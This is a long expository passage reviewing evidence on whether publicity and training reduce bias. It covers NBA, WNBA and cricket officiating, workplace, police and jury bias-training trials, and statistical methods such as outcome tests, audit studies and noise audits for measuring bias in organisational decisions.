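Television networks, talk radio and sports pages covered the finding widely, and star players and the league's commissioner commented on it. Donnellon (2007), in *Are NBA refs whistling Dixie?*, told newspaper readers that the bias appeared in the calls of both White and Black officials, so no referee could assume it concerned only the others. Referees were still only made aware of the bias in general, because none received a figure for their own calls, but the evidence came from their own games and concerned a profession of roughly sixty people.

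Pope and his colleagues then measured the bias in two new sets of seasons, one before the coverage and one after. The table names each season by the year it began.

| Seasons | Own-race bias (fouls per 48 minutes) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 | 0.182 | 0.062 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 2003–2006 | 0.230 | 0.093 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
| 2007–2010 | 0.000 | 0.089 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

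The middle row shows that the original finding wasn't a fluke and that the bias wasn't already fading before the press coverage.

The evidence that the bias fell is weaker than it looks in the table. The estimated change is 0.230 with a standard error of 0.130, which gives a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.48. If the bias hadn't changed, chance would still produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Combining both earlier periods gives a more precise starting point and an estimated fall of about 0.20, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.40. The bias probably fell, but Pope and colleagues go too far when they write that it "completely disappeared", since the later data are compatible with a bias of up to 0.17.

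There was also no comparison group. Referees called fewer fouls on everyone after 2007 (4.17 per 48 minutes, down from 4.43), so other things about the game or refereeing were changing too. In July 2007, two months after the coverage, the press reported that the FBI was investigating the NBA referee Tim Donaghy over betting on games, and he pleaded guilty to federal charges in August. This gave every referee a reason unrelated to race to expect closer attention.

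Pope and his colleagues checked some other explanations. Of 66 regular referees, 11 left or cut back sharply after the coverage, but they had been no more biased than those who stayed, and the 12 new regulars were no less biased than their colleagues. The share of mixed-race crews rose up to 2007 and then slowly fell, so it doesn't fit as an explanation for a lasting drop in bias. League administrators said by phone that they hadn't discussed the research with the referees or changed their training or incentives. But a phone call is weak evidence of what supervisors told referees over four seasons.

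The 2014 working paper *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* concluded that individual referees had most likely become aware of their bias and changed how they made decisions. The abstract of the 2018 published version, which has the same title, is more cautious. It lists voluntary changes by referees, pressure from the institution and adjustments by players as possible explanations, and describes the result as a new kind of Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching.

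If players changed how they played, the bias could disappear from the statistics without any referee becoming fairer. A White player who had read that Black referees call more fouls on White players might defend more carefully when he saw an all-Black crew. He would then be called for fewer fouls, even if the referees judged him as harshly as before.

### The bias returns

*Revisiting Racial Bias in NBA Refereeing* (Pipke, 2025) assembled a new dataset covering 1988 to 2025 and confirmed that racial bias was present until 2007 and largely absent from 2007 to 2014. The bias returned from 2015 to 2019 and disappeared again from 2020. It was also lower where and when local Black Lives Matter protests were more intense.

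This is roughly what one would expect if publicity makes referees more careful but the effect fades. Referees who joined the league later may never have seen the 2007 coverage, and the others may have stopped thinking about it. The nationwide protests of 2020 would have brought the subject back.

Chance could produce some of the same pattern. If the true bias were a constant 0.1 fouls per 48 minutes, estimates as imprecise as the one for 2007–2010 would mostly fall between −0.07 and 0.27, so the bias would seem to be present in some periods and absent in others. The protest result is a correlation, and places with large protests differ from other places in many ways.

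Other things also changed in 2020. The NBA finished that season without spectators and began the next one in empty arenas, and it had just started letting coaches challenge one call per game. *Implicit Biases in Refereeing* (Pelechrinis, 2022) found that refereeing mistakes late in close games favoured the home team from 2015 to 2019 but hardly at all from 2020 to 2022. The protests of 2020 were not about home-team bias, so something else probably reduced it, and that may have reduced racial bias as well.

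### Fouls that referees let go

Since 2015 the NBA has published a review of the last two minutes of every close game, covering both the fouls referees called and those they missed. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2024), in *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, had assistants watch video clips to identify the referee responsible for each decision. This avoids the main weakness of earlier studies, which could only compare whole crews.

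They found no own-race bias in the fouls that referees called, whether the calls were right or wrong. But a foul was 27% more likely to go uncalled if the player who committed it was the same race as the referee. Black referees accounted for most of this effect, and they showed no such favouritism when both of their colleagues were White.

If a referee misses 12 of every 100 fouls by players of another race, the same referee would miss about 15 of every 100 by players of their own race, and so would call 85 fouls instead of 88. That difference of nearly 4% is about as large as the bias in the original NBA data.

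Wrong calls are more visible than missed fouls. In their 2022 working paper, Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found that referees who made more wrong calls during the season were less likely to officiate in the playoffs, while missed fouls made no difference. The published abstract omits that contrast but reports that referees adjust from month to month only for wrong calls. Referees may therefore have removed their bias only from the decisions that attract more attention.

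This would also help reconcile Mocan and Osborne-Christenson's results with Pipke's. Pipke counted fouls called over whole games and found that the bias had returned by 2015–2019. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found no bias in calls from the last two minutes of close games, calls that the league later reviews in public.

Pelechrinis looked for racial bias in technical fouls, which mostly punish unsporting behaviour and leave more to the referee's judgement than ordinary fouls do. He found none between 2015 and 2022. He avoided ordinary fouls because only about 3% of those called late in close games are mistakes, so most of them reveal little about the referee's preferences. However, technical fouls are rare, and a referee who has to single out one player in front of the whole arena may be more careful than usual.

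### Correcting a bias that may not have existed

The 2007 publicity also reached referees in the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA), a separate group whom no one had accused of racial bias. Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2026), in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, applied the NBA method to 2,359 WNBA games from 2004 to 2014. They classified race from photographs, once with an algorithm and once with human raters. They also measured the difference between each player's skin tone and the referee crew's average, on a scale from dark to light.

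The table gives the bias in fouls per 40 minutes, the length of a WNBA game, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means referees favoured players who were unlike themselves. For skin tone, the table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference.

| Measure | 2004–2006 | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, by algorithm | 0.08 (−0.33 to 0.48) | −0.18 (−0.47 to 0.10) | 0.21 (−0.11 to 0.54) |
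| Race, by human raters | 0.11 (−0.23 to 0.44) | −0.26 (−0.51 to −0.01) | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.50) |
| Skin tone | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.03) | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

Colombe and colleagues conclude that WNBA referees weren't biased before the publicity, overcorrected after it, and later went back to normal. The flexible correction model predicts this pattern when people correct for a bias they don't have.

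The results for race don't establish this on their own. The NBA's bias of 0.230 fouls per 48 minutes equals 0.19 per 40 minutes, and both intervals for 2004–2006 easily include it, so referees in the women's league may have been just as biased as those in the NBA. The reversal in 2007–2010 is statistically significant with the human raters' classification but not with the algorithm's. The skin tone results are stronger evidence because they are much more precise and show almost no bias at first, then a clear reversal. But all three rows come from the same games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

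As in the NBA, there is no comparison group. There is also no direct evidence that WNBA referees were thinking about the news. The league considered bias training unnecessary because of its strong commitment to equality. That commitment might have made its referees especially worried about being unfair, but this is a guess.

The change was mainly in calls against players whose skin tone differed most from the referees'. Referees seem to have gone easier on these players rather than harder on players who looked like themselves. The data can't show whether referees were letting real fouls go, which would make refereeing worse, or had stopped making doubtful calls, which would not.

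### Home umpires in cricket

International cricket used to let the host country supply both umpires, and visiting teams often accused them of favouring the home side. The sport began using one neutral umpire per match in 1994 and two in 2002. Later research supported the accusations. Home umpires returned in 2020, when the pandemic restricted travel, and by then their reputation for bias was well established.

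*Can awareness reduce (and reverse) identity-driven bias in judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) compares 90 Test matches (international cricket matches that last up to five days) from before the pandemic with 63 played during it. It focuses on "leg before wicket" decisions, in which a batter is out if the ball hits their leg and the umpire judges that it would otherwise have hit the wicket.

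Under neutral umpires, home batters were given out leg before wicket 1.28 times per innings and away batters 1.60 times. After adjusting for the strength of the teams, the ground and the length of the innings, the researchers estimated that home batters got 26% fewer of these decisions against them. Under home umpires the gap shrank to about 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The change was significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers also adjusted for how often teams asked for a video review, it fell by half and was no longer significant at that level.

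Chowdhury and colleagues read the equal numbers of decisions against each team as a sign that home umpires leaned against their own side. That depends on why home batters had an advantage under neutral umpires. If they were better at playing on familiar ground, a fair umpire would have given fewer decisions against them, so home umpires who gave equal numbers were overcorrecting. But if the crowd had been influencing the neutral umpires, equal numbers could mean that home umpires resisted that pressure and were fair.

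The pandemic also brought less experienced pairs of umpires, empty stadiums, more video reviews and a ban on polishing the ball with saliva. The researchers adjusted for some of these changes, but they can't completely isolate the effect of the umpires' nationality.

One explanation for a reversal doesn't require umpires to learn anything about themselves. In this model, an umpire gets some extra satisfaction from favouring the home team, but any controversial decision brings criticism, and favouring the home team brings more. Suppose the extra satisfaction is worth 5 points, and criticism takes away 3 points for a home-team decision and 1 for an away-team one. The umpire multiplies these deductions by a weight equal to their average divided by their difference, here 2/2 = 1. The extra deduction for favouring the home team is then 2 × 1 = 2, which is less than 5, so the umpire favours the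 home team.

Now suppose that publicity adds 4 points to the penalty for every controversial decision, raising the penalties to 7 and 5. The difference is still 2, but the weight rises to 6/2 = 3, so the extra penalty for favouring the home team is 6. The umpire now favours the visitors. With a fixed weight, adding the same penalty to both decisions would change nothing, so the reversal comes entirely from assuming that people become more sensitive to criticism as it increases. The assumption is plausible, but the cricket data don't test it directly.

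Home umpires did face public criticism. In January 2021 the commentator Aakash Chopra complained to his four million Twitter followers about two leg before wicket decisions. He said he wasn't calling home umpires biased, but that their credibility was in question.

### Self-knowledge or an audience

The NBA referees learned that they were biased on the same day they learned that the public knew it, so their behaviour afterwards can't show whether they would have changed if they had been told privately. Pope and his colleagues leave this question open.

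Older evidence from baseball shows that scrutiny can reduce bias without any news about it. The economist Daniel Hamermesh and three colleagues analysed every major league pitch from 2004 to 2006. According to the University of Texas at Austin (2007), where Hamermesh worked, umpires favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but less so at ballparks with electronic monitoring, in front of large crowds and on decisive pitches. These differences appeared within the same seasons, before the researchers presented their findings, so the umpires can't have been reacting to the findings. Umpires may also concentrate harder on decisive pitches, but that wouldn't explain the effect of electronic monitoring.

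The kind of scrutiny seems to matter. *Peer pressure and discrimination* (Fernando and George, 2024) found that home umpires in cricket were less biased when they worked beside a neutral colleague, even though each umpire makes his own decisions. Evaluation by monitors they couldn't see didn't reduce the bias. The improvement was temporary, which suggests that umpires were responding to the colleague's presence and hadn't learned to judge differently.

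The WNBA result, if right, is hard to explain by accurate self-knowledge, because referees with no bias had none to discover in themselves. They must have either wrongly suspected themselves of bias or worried that others would suspect them.

People sometimes change their decisions without public exposure, though. The Italian teachers changed their marks after getting feedback privately, although they may have been thinking of what pupils and parents would say.

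A league could test this by privately telling a random half of its referees about the bias and following both halves for a season or two, as long as the news didn't leak. Testing personal feedback would be much harder. Even with four seasons of games from the whole league, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09 fouls. Each referee works roughly one game in seventeen, so a personal figure based on the same four seasons would be mostly noise, with a standard error of at least 0.37, well above the bias itself.

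## Evaluations of bias training in police forces, companies and universities

Most people hear about bias in a course at work, rather than from the front page of a newspaper as the NBA referees did. According to *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* (Cox, 2022), these courses commonly cover the history of inequality between groups, evidence that bias persists, implicit bias, White privilege, what exclusion feels like, and the benefits of a diverse workforce.

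*Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course* (Sabin, Guenther and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical course, a 35–40 minute online session for American clinicians who also teach. The course defines implicit bias, presents the history of racism in medicine and evidence of discrimination in care, and lists strategies for limiting bias, but it doesn't include any practice in using them.

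A course like this mostly addresses the first two steps of the mental contamination model. It teaches people that bias exists, which may help them notice it, and gives them reasons to correct it. The list of strategies is meant to help with the last step, changing the response. Participants rarely learn how large their own bias is, and courses that try to measure it usually rely on the IAT, which is too imprecise for this.

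### Treating prejudice as a habit

The best-studied programme comes from Patricia Devine's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Devine compares implicit bias to a bad habit. Stereotypes learned in childhood keep coming to mind automatically even after people have rejected them. Breaking the habit takes awareness, motivation and a lot of practice.

Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, tested the programme on 91 psychology students, none of them Black. All of them took a race IAT and learned their score. A randomly chosen 38 then went home, while the other 53 watched a 45-minute interactive slideshow. It explained how implicit bias develops and whom it harms, and then taught five strategies:

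- Replace stereotypes: notice a stereotyped response, think about why it occurred, and choose a different one.
- Imagine people who don't fit the stereotype, such as a friend or a famous person.
- Look for specific information about a person instead of relying on their group.
- Take the perspective of someone in the group.
- Seek more contact with members of the group.

The students also thought of situations in their own lives where they could use each strategy. The table shows their average D scores.

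| Group | Before | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and programme | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Score only | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

After adjustment for starting scores, the trained students' IAT scores were 0.19 lower than the others', a difference that chance would rarely produce. Some of the gap at four weeks came from a rise in the comparison group's scores. Learning their scores did not lower them, which is weak evidence against relying on personal feedback alone. The trained students also became more concerned about discrimination and more willing to predict that they would act with more bias than they should. But the trial measured only IAT scores and questionnaire answers, so it couldn't show whether they treated anyone differently.

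Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the prejudice habit*, repeated the experiment with 292 students and didn't replicate its effect on bias scores. Scores fell by about 0.15 over two weeks in both groups. The programme probably had little to do with this fall, because the students took the IAT every other day and scores tend to drift towards zero with practice. The trained group scored only about 0.03 lower than the untrained group (95% interval from 0.09 lower to 0.04 higher), which is hard to reconcile with the original 0.19. The researchers point out that so much practice could have hidden a real effect, but a 2022 review, *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, notes that nobody has reproduced the original result.

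The students' awareness of their own bias rose at first but returned to its starting level in the second week. Their concern about discrimination increased relative to the comparison group, as in the first trial, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

The students also described their recent thoughts and conversations about race. Trained students were more likely to mention someone else acting with bias (about 8% of descriptions, compared with 3%) and to call a bias wrong (17%, compared with 8%). The programme had no clear effect on how often they described acting with bias themselves. It may therefore have made them more alert to other people's bias, which people already notice readily.

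The programme is based on the theory that practice breaks the habit, but the students didn't practise much. They reported using the five strategies about nine times in total over the two weeks, and for each strategy the most common answer was that they hadn't used it at all. Reported use fell by about 12% a day, although some students may just have got tired of the survey. Students who used the strategies more didn't clearly do better on the main measures.

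Two years later, the researchers invited the same students to comment on a planned section of the student newspaper, without mentioning the earlier study. The students read an essay arguing that racial stereotypes are useful and harmless. Of those who had been through the programme, 79% posted a comment disagreeing with the essay, compared with 48% of the others. This is the programme's best evidence of a lasting effect on individual behaviour, but only 77 of the 292 students completed the survey. The two groups didn't clearly differ in how much they disagreed with the essay in private, or in how much they gave to a charity working against racial discrimination. The programme may have made people readier to speak up, which is useful in meetings, but this doesn't show that they would judge an applicant more fairly.

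### Hiring in university departments

The same laboratory adapted the programme to address gender bias and tried it on the university's staff. In *Effect of an Intervention to Break the Gender Bias Habit for Faculty*, Carnes, Devine and colleagues (2015) matched 92 science, engineering and medicine departments in 46 pairs and randomly chose one department from each pair for a two-and-a-half-hour workshop.

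The workshop was more specific than most training. It taught the academics to recognise six forms of gender bias, such as valuing the same qualification differently depending on who has it. They then discussed case studies, learned the five strategies and wrote down what they would do. The presenters also warned them against trying to ignore gender or trusting their own objectivity.

Only 301 of the 1,137 academics invited (26%) attended the workshop on gender bias. Three months later, staff in the workshop departments reported more awareness of their own bias and more confidence that they could act against it, but their scores on the Implicit Association Test had changed no more than those of staff in the other departments. They didn't report taking more action either, except in departments where at least a quarter of the staff had attended. Carnes and colleagues see this as a sign that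 change needs a critical mass. But the study didn't control how many staff attended from each department, and departments where many people gave up an afternoon for the workshop were probably more willing to act in the first place.

Devine, Forscher and colleagues then looked at whom the departments hired in the two years before the workshops and the two years after (*A gender bias habit-breaking intervention led to increased hiring of female faculty*, 2017).

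| Departments | Hires before | Women | Hires after | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 85 | 32% | 101 | 47% |
| No workshop | 109 | 33% | 113 | 32% |

If the workshop departments had kept hiring women at the old rate, they would have hired about 32 instead of 47. About 15 more women across 46 departments is a large effect for a one-afternoon workshop that most of the staff did not attend.

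The estimate is also uncertain. The odds that a new hire was a woman rose by a factor of 2.23 in the workshop departments relative to the others, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 5.41. For departments where women started at 32% of new hires, that interval runs from a slight fall to a rise to about 72%. If the workshop had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The researchers registered this analysis in advance, so they can't have picked it for its result. They had already included nearly every eligible department, so they had little room to enlarge the sample.

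The share of women on the whole staff didn't clearly change, but a clear change was very unlikely within two years because 15 people are little more than 1% of the staff in those departments. Women's share of departures from the workshop departments rose from 12% to 27%, mostly because fewer men were leaving, so the departments weren't simply replacing women who had left.

Even if the effect is real, it isn't clear that anyone judged candidates more fairly. Devine and colleagues suggest that the departments may have sought out more women, made them more offers, or become more attractive places to work. Only some of these changes involve correcting a biased judgement, and the hiring records don't include the applicants who were turned down.

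### An hour online at a global company

Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, ran a larger trial at a global company. The company invited 10,983 salaried employees to take a voluntary course, and 3,016 people in 63 countries started it. The researchers randomly assigned them to training on bias or a similar-looking course on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up.

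In about an hour of bias training, employees learned how stereotypes affect decisions at work, took an Implicit Association Test on gender and careers, received their score, and practised strategies on realistic situations. One version covered only gender and another included race and other groups, but the two had similar effects.

On questionnaires at the end, trained employees expressed more support for women (by 0.15 standard deviations) and stronger intentions to include them (0.15), and were more willing to say they were as biased as other people (0.22). The first two effects came mainly from employees outside the United States, who had been less supportive to begin with.

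The researchers then measured three decisions that seemed unrelated to the course. Three weeks after enrolment closed, the company asked employees to invite up to five colleagues for an informal mentoring coffee. Three weeks after that, it asked them to nominate colleagues for recognition. At 14 weeks, it asked whether they would talk on the phone to a new employee, who was a man for some and a woman for others.

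| Decision | Effect on all employees | Group with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Women invited for coffee, per employee | +0.003 | American women: +0.20 |
| Women nominated, per employee | +0.002 | Americans: +0.012 |
| Extra willingness to call a woman rather than a man | +5 percentage points | Women: +13 percentage points |

None of the overall effects was statistically significant. For the coffee invitations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so the training is unlikely to have produced more than one extra invitation to a woman for every 18 employees. Trained Americans as a whole invited 0.09 more women each. Because the overall average was near zero, trained employees elsewhere must have invited about 0.05 fewer, although that could be chance.

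The effect on American women is the most convincing of the subgroup results, since chance would produce one that large only about once in a thousand tries. But it came mainly from women using the scheme to meet senior colleagues of either sex. They may have responded to news about bias by looking after their own careers, which doesn't mean that their judgement of other women had become less biased. The other subgroup results are weaker, and with three decisions and several subgroups, one or two could easily be due to chance.

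Race was a secondary topic, with slightly better results. Trained Americans nominated an average of 0.017 more colleagues from racial minorities each for recognition, and perhaps invited more of them for coffee. Overall, the training changed the attitudes of the less supportive groups but not their behaviour, and the people who did change their behaviour were mostly those who already supported women.

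### A day's training for police officers

Bias training matters more in policing than in most jobs because a biased decision can lead to a search or a shooting. In 2018 the New York Police Department began giving its officers a one-day course on implicit bias. Robert Worden and colleagues randomized the order in which groups of officers took it, so they could compare officers who had taken the course with those who had not yet done so.

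The officers knew more about implicit bias after the course, and more than half later said they had tried to use what they had learned. But the researchers found no good evidence that the course reduced racial and ethnic disparities in stops, searches, arrests or the use of force.

This is strong evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have gone undetected. Trained and untrained officers work together, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of training. Disparities in stops also depend on where commanders send patrols and what the public reports. Even a perfectly fair officer might stop mostly Black people if he patrols a mostly Black neighbourhood.

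In 2023 Calvin Lai and Jaclyn Lisnek published a study of 3,764 officers who took a different day-long course. Straight afterwards, the officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it and intended to do more to counter it. A month later they still knew more, but the course hadn't produced a lasting rise in their concern or in their use of strategies to counter bias. This fits the New York result, since an officer who remembers what implicit bias is but no longer worries about it has little reason to act differently.

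### What jurors hear from a judge

Many American courts now warn jurors about implicit bias through a short video or instructions from the judge. Most experiments on these warnings have used fictional criminal trials in which people showed no bias against Black defendants even without a warning, so there was no such bias to reduce.

In *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts*, Lawrence, Gittings and colleagues (2025) summarise their own experiment, in which White participants decided a civil case brought by either a Black or a White plaintiff. Participants who heard a judge's instructions about implicit bias were 1.65 times more likely to favour the Black plaintiff than those who heard only standard instructions. The instructions about bias didn't change how participants treated the White plaintiff. An educational video didn't make participants more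 likely to favour the Black plaintiff.

However, jurors with more openly negative views of Black people were less likely to favour the Black plaintiff, and neither the video nor the instructions weakened that link. For example, if the instructions raised support for him from 30% to 40% among the most prejudiced jurors and from 50% to 60% among the least prejudiced, he would win more often, but prejudice would affect the verdict as much as before. The least prejudiced jurors may have had no bias to correct. Lawrence and colleagues add that they can't tell whether jurors became less biased or only wanted to look unbiased.

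Participants generally approved of both kinds of warning, including the videos that hadn't helped Black plaintiffs. Approval is therefore a poor guide to whether training works, though many organisations measure little else.

### Asking doctors a year later

Medicine has many bias courses, but few trials observe what doctors do. Sabin and colleagues later asked the 119 clinicians who had taken their short online course whether it had affected their teaching or practice. Of the 56 who replied, 42 (75%) said it had.

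That figure is weak evidence of how the clinicians treated patients. The other 63 didn't answer, and people who got nothing from the course had less reason to reply. If none of those 63 had changed, the share would be 35% instead of 75%. Only 23 clinicians, 19% of the original group, reported an effect on their clinical practice in general. Some of the reported effects were also vague, such as "Yes, I do think about bias all the time".

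The study also had no comparison group. The clinicians took the course in late 2019 and answered these questions between December 2020 and March 2021, after the nationwide protests over racism and during a pandemic that had hit minorities hard. Many doctors who had never taken the course would probably have said they were thinking about bias more than they had a year earlier.

Doctors can't know by introspection how they would have treated the same patients without the course, so even sincere answers prove little about its effect. The New York officers also said they were using their training, but their records showed no clear change. Sabin and colleagues' survey can show what clinicians remember and which strategies they find practical, but it can't show that patients got fairer care.

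### Was the training badly designed?

Defenders of bias training accept that most courses fail, but blame their design. Cox, who co-wrote the three habit-breaking papers led by Devine and Forscher, argues that the typical course assumes an "information deficit model", in which people behave badly because they lack information. But a dermatologist may explain the dangers of skin cancer to patients who already know about them and still don't wear sunscreen. Cox thinks training should instead build on people's existing wish to be fair and give them tools they can keep using, much as cognitive behavioural therapy teaches patients to handle their own negative thoughts.

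This is a reasonable criticism of a 40-minute lecture. It also fits the evidence on reasoning errors, where games with practice and feedback usually did better than videos. But it doesn't explain Chang and colleagues' results, because their course included personal feedback, strategies and practice, and still had no clear overall effect on behaviour. Length isn't an obvious explanation either, since the first habit-breaking session was shorter than the company's course, and the New York police trained for a whole day.

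Perhaps the strategies are the weak part of the training. Imagining an admirable member of a group is meant to weaken a stereotype in general, but the large meta-analysis of attempts to change implicit associations found that even attempts that changed them hardly affected behaviour. None of the five strategies specifies exactly what a manager should do with the next application form.

Some defenders of bias training blame its poor results on making it mandatory. Schmader and colleagues cite research on companies that required diversity training, where the numbers of Black and Asian women in management fell by 9% and 5% respectively over five years. Voluntary courses were associated with modest gains for some minorities. But companies may require training because they are already in trouble, so the training may not have caused the declines. Voluntary training also reaches fewer people. About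 a quarter of those invited took part at both the company and the university, and they were probably not the people who needed it most.

Defenders of training also argue that researchers test it on outcomes that individuals barely control. This is a fair point about police stops, but employees fully controlled whom they invited for coffee. The most encouraging result in this literature is about hiring, which no single professor controls. A workshop may work better on a department than on its members individually, because colleagues who have learned the same terms can point out a bias in a meeting that the person who has it would never have noticed.

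The effect on hiring is worth testing in a new trial. If it is as large as the Wisconsin estimate, the trial would need roughly 220 departments to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which means recruiting two or three universities the size of Wisconsin.

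## How an organisation can measure bias in its decisions

A professor who spent a decade on every hiring committee in one department of the Wisconsin trial would have seen about ten hires. That is far too few to tell whether the department was too reluctant to choose women, and even the trial's records of about 400 hires were barely enough.

A single decision can reveal bias only if somebody knows the reason for it, and usually nobody does, perhaps not even the person who made it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thinks one decision can be enough to show bias. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he says that people recognise bias when, for example, an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman. His example assumes that the employer's reason is already known.

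### Raw and adjusted gaps

Suppose a company considers 400 men and 400 women for promotion, and promotes 120 of the men (30%) and 100 of the women (25%). The raw gap of 5 percentage points is hard to interpret, because the men and women may differ in ways that should affect promotion. The company therefore groups them by the performance ratings their managers gave them.

| Manager's rating | Men | Men promoted | Women | Women promoted |
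|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 240 | 96 (40%) | 160 | 64 (40%) |
| Low | 160 | 24 (15%) | 240 | 36 (15%) |

Among employees with the same rating, the company promoted men and women at the same rate, so the promotion gap is zero after adjusting for ratings. If the ratings are accurate, the promotions look fair. But if the women's work was as good as the men's and managers rated it lower, the ratings are biased and adjusting for them hides the bias. If the women had received as many high ratings as the men, they would have got 120 promotions instead of 100.

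Leaving out a relevant control can cause the opposite error. If the ratings are accurate and the company ignores them, it will find a bias against women that doesn't exist. Adding controls until the gap disappears is therefore no better than using none. A sensible company would calculate the gap with and without each doubtful control, and check whether the ratings themselves differ between men and women. Blind marks, like those from the Italian national tests, are a much safer control than a manager's opinion.

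### Checking how decisions turned out

Researchers can use the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, without knowing everything the decision-maker knew. If a bank sets a higher standard for group B than for group A, only the safest applicants from group B will get loans. Borrowers from group B should then repay more often than borrowers from group A, so a higher repayment rate in group B would be a sign of bias against that group.

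The test can fail when risk is spread differently within the two groups. Suppose half of group A's applicants have an 82% chance of repaying and the other half 98%. In group B, half have an 82% chance and the other half 90%.

| Who gets a loan | Group A borrowers who repay | Group B borrowers who repay | Conclusion from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 80% | 90% | 86% | Bias against A |
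| Group A above 80%, group B above 85% | 90% | 90% | No bias |

Comparing the average repayment rates of two groups' borrowers can give a misleading measure of a bank's bias, because a stricter rule for one group only affects applicants near the cutoff. A bank that lends to everyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying treats both groups alike, but this test can make it seem biased against group A. The test can also miss bias when a bank refuses people from group B who have an 82% chance of repaying but lends to equally risky people from group A.

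Economists who study bail have partly solved this problem. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can estimate what happens to defendants whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one wouldn't. Most companies don't assign applicants to reviewers at random, though some could.

The outcome also has to be free of bias. Whether someone repaid a loan is fairly objective, but a company that judges its hiring by supervisors' ratings of new employees has the same problem as with the promotions.

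### Matched fictitious applications

An experiment avoids much of this guesswork. Researchers send employers invented applications that are equivalent on average, and randomly give each one a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex. A consistent difference in replies must then come from the employer's reaction to the name. In a study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, applications with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal, according to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago.

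That study showed discrimination in general but couldn't identify which employers were responsible. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs four pairs of applications, with one Black and one White name in each pair. Companies contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

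Discrimination varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the companies' gaps had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points because some favoured men and others favoured women. An average for the whole economy would have hidden both kinds of discrimination.

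A name might also suggest an applicant's social class. If employers were mainly reacting to class, they should have treated some Black names noticeably better than others. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) found no clear differences between names of the same race and sex, which makes this explanation less likely.

Testing with invented applicants measures bias only in the first step of hiring. An employer might contact applicants fairly and then discriminate at the interview, which invented applicants can't attend. The method also doesn't suit promotions or senior jobs, because the company knows the candidates or can easily check their past. A small firm wouldn't have enough vacancies to test. The method also takes up recruiters' time with fake applications.

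### The noise audit

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that organisations also measure how much their staff disagree. In a noise audit, an organisation writes some realistic cases and gives the same ones to everyone who does a particular job. Each person has to give a precise answer, such as a price. The organisation doesn't need to know the right answer to see how far the judgements differ.

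*How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, describes an audit at an insurance company. The median difference between underwriters' prices for the same policy was 55% of their average. For example, one underwriter might ask $7,250 and another $12,750. The median difference between claims adjusters' payouts was 43%. When 828 senior executives were asked how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

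Bias and noise both contribute to the total error in a set of judgements:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose three assessors give scores of 60, 65 and 70 to a candidate who deserves 70. Their errors are −10, −5 and 0. The bias is the average error, −5, and its square is 25. The noise is the standard deviation of the errors, and its square is (25 + 0 + 25)/3 = 16.7. The mean squared error is (100 + 25 + 0)/3 = 41.7, which equals 25 + 16.7. Eliminating the bias would reduce the mean squared error to 16.7, and eliminating the noise would reduce it to 25.

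This is a good argument for taking noise seriously where accuracy is the only goal, as in setting an insurance price. It is less convincing for hiring, because noise harms some applicants and helps others more or less at random, while a group bias harms the same people at one employer after another. An organisation can therefore reasonably care more about bias than the formula implies.

*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article about radiation oncology, explains how to divide noise further:

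system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, such as one oncologist always marking out a larger treatment area than another. Pattern noise occurs when judges react differently to particular cases. For example, two oncologists may differ only over one type of tumour.

If every manager gives men 5 points too many, the company has a bias. But if half of the managers favour men by 5 points and the other half favour women by 5, the average gap is zero and the unequal treatment counts as pattern noise. An ordinary noise audit can't separate this from other disagreements, because every manager sees the same version of each candidate's file. A company could measure its average gender bias by putting a man's name on each file for a random half of the managers and a woman's name for the rest. Measuring each manager's own bias would take many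 more files.

*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) reports that differences between judges accounted for more of the variation in scores of published research than differences between papers did. The article concludes that "the problem is noise, not bias", but this conclusion covers only the possible biases it examined.

### Why one manager's figure is mostly chance

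A company that finds a gap in approval rates between two groups will want to know which managers are responsible. If a manager decides on *n* applicants from each group and approves a share *p* of each, the standard error of that manager's gap is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 applicants per group and approval near 50%, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

| Decisions per group | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin |
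|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | ±20 points |
| 200 | 5 points | ±10 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | ±5 points |

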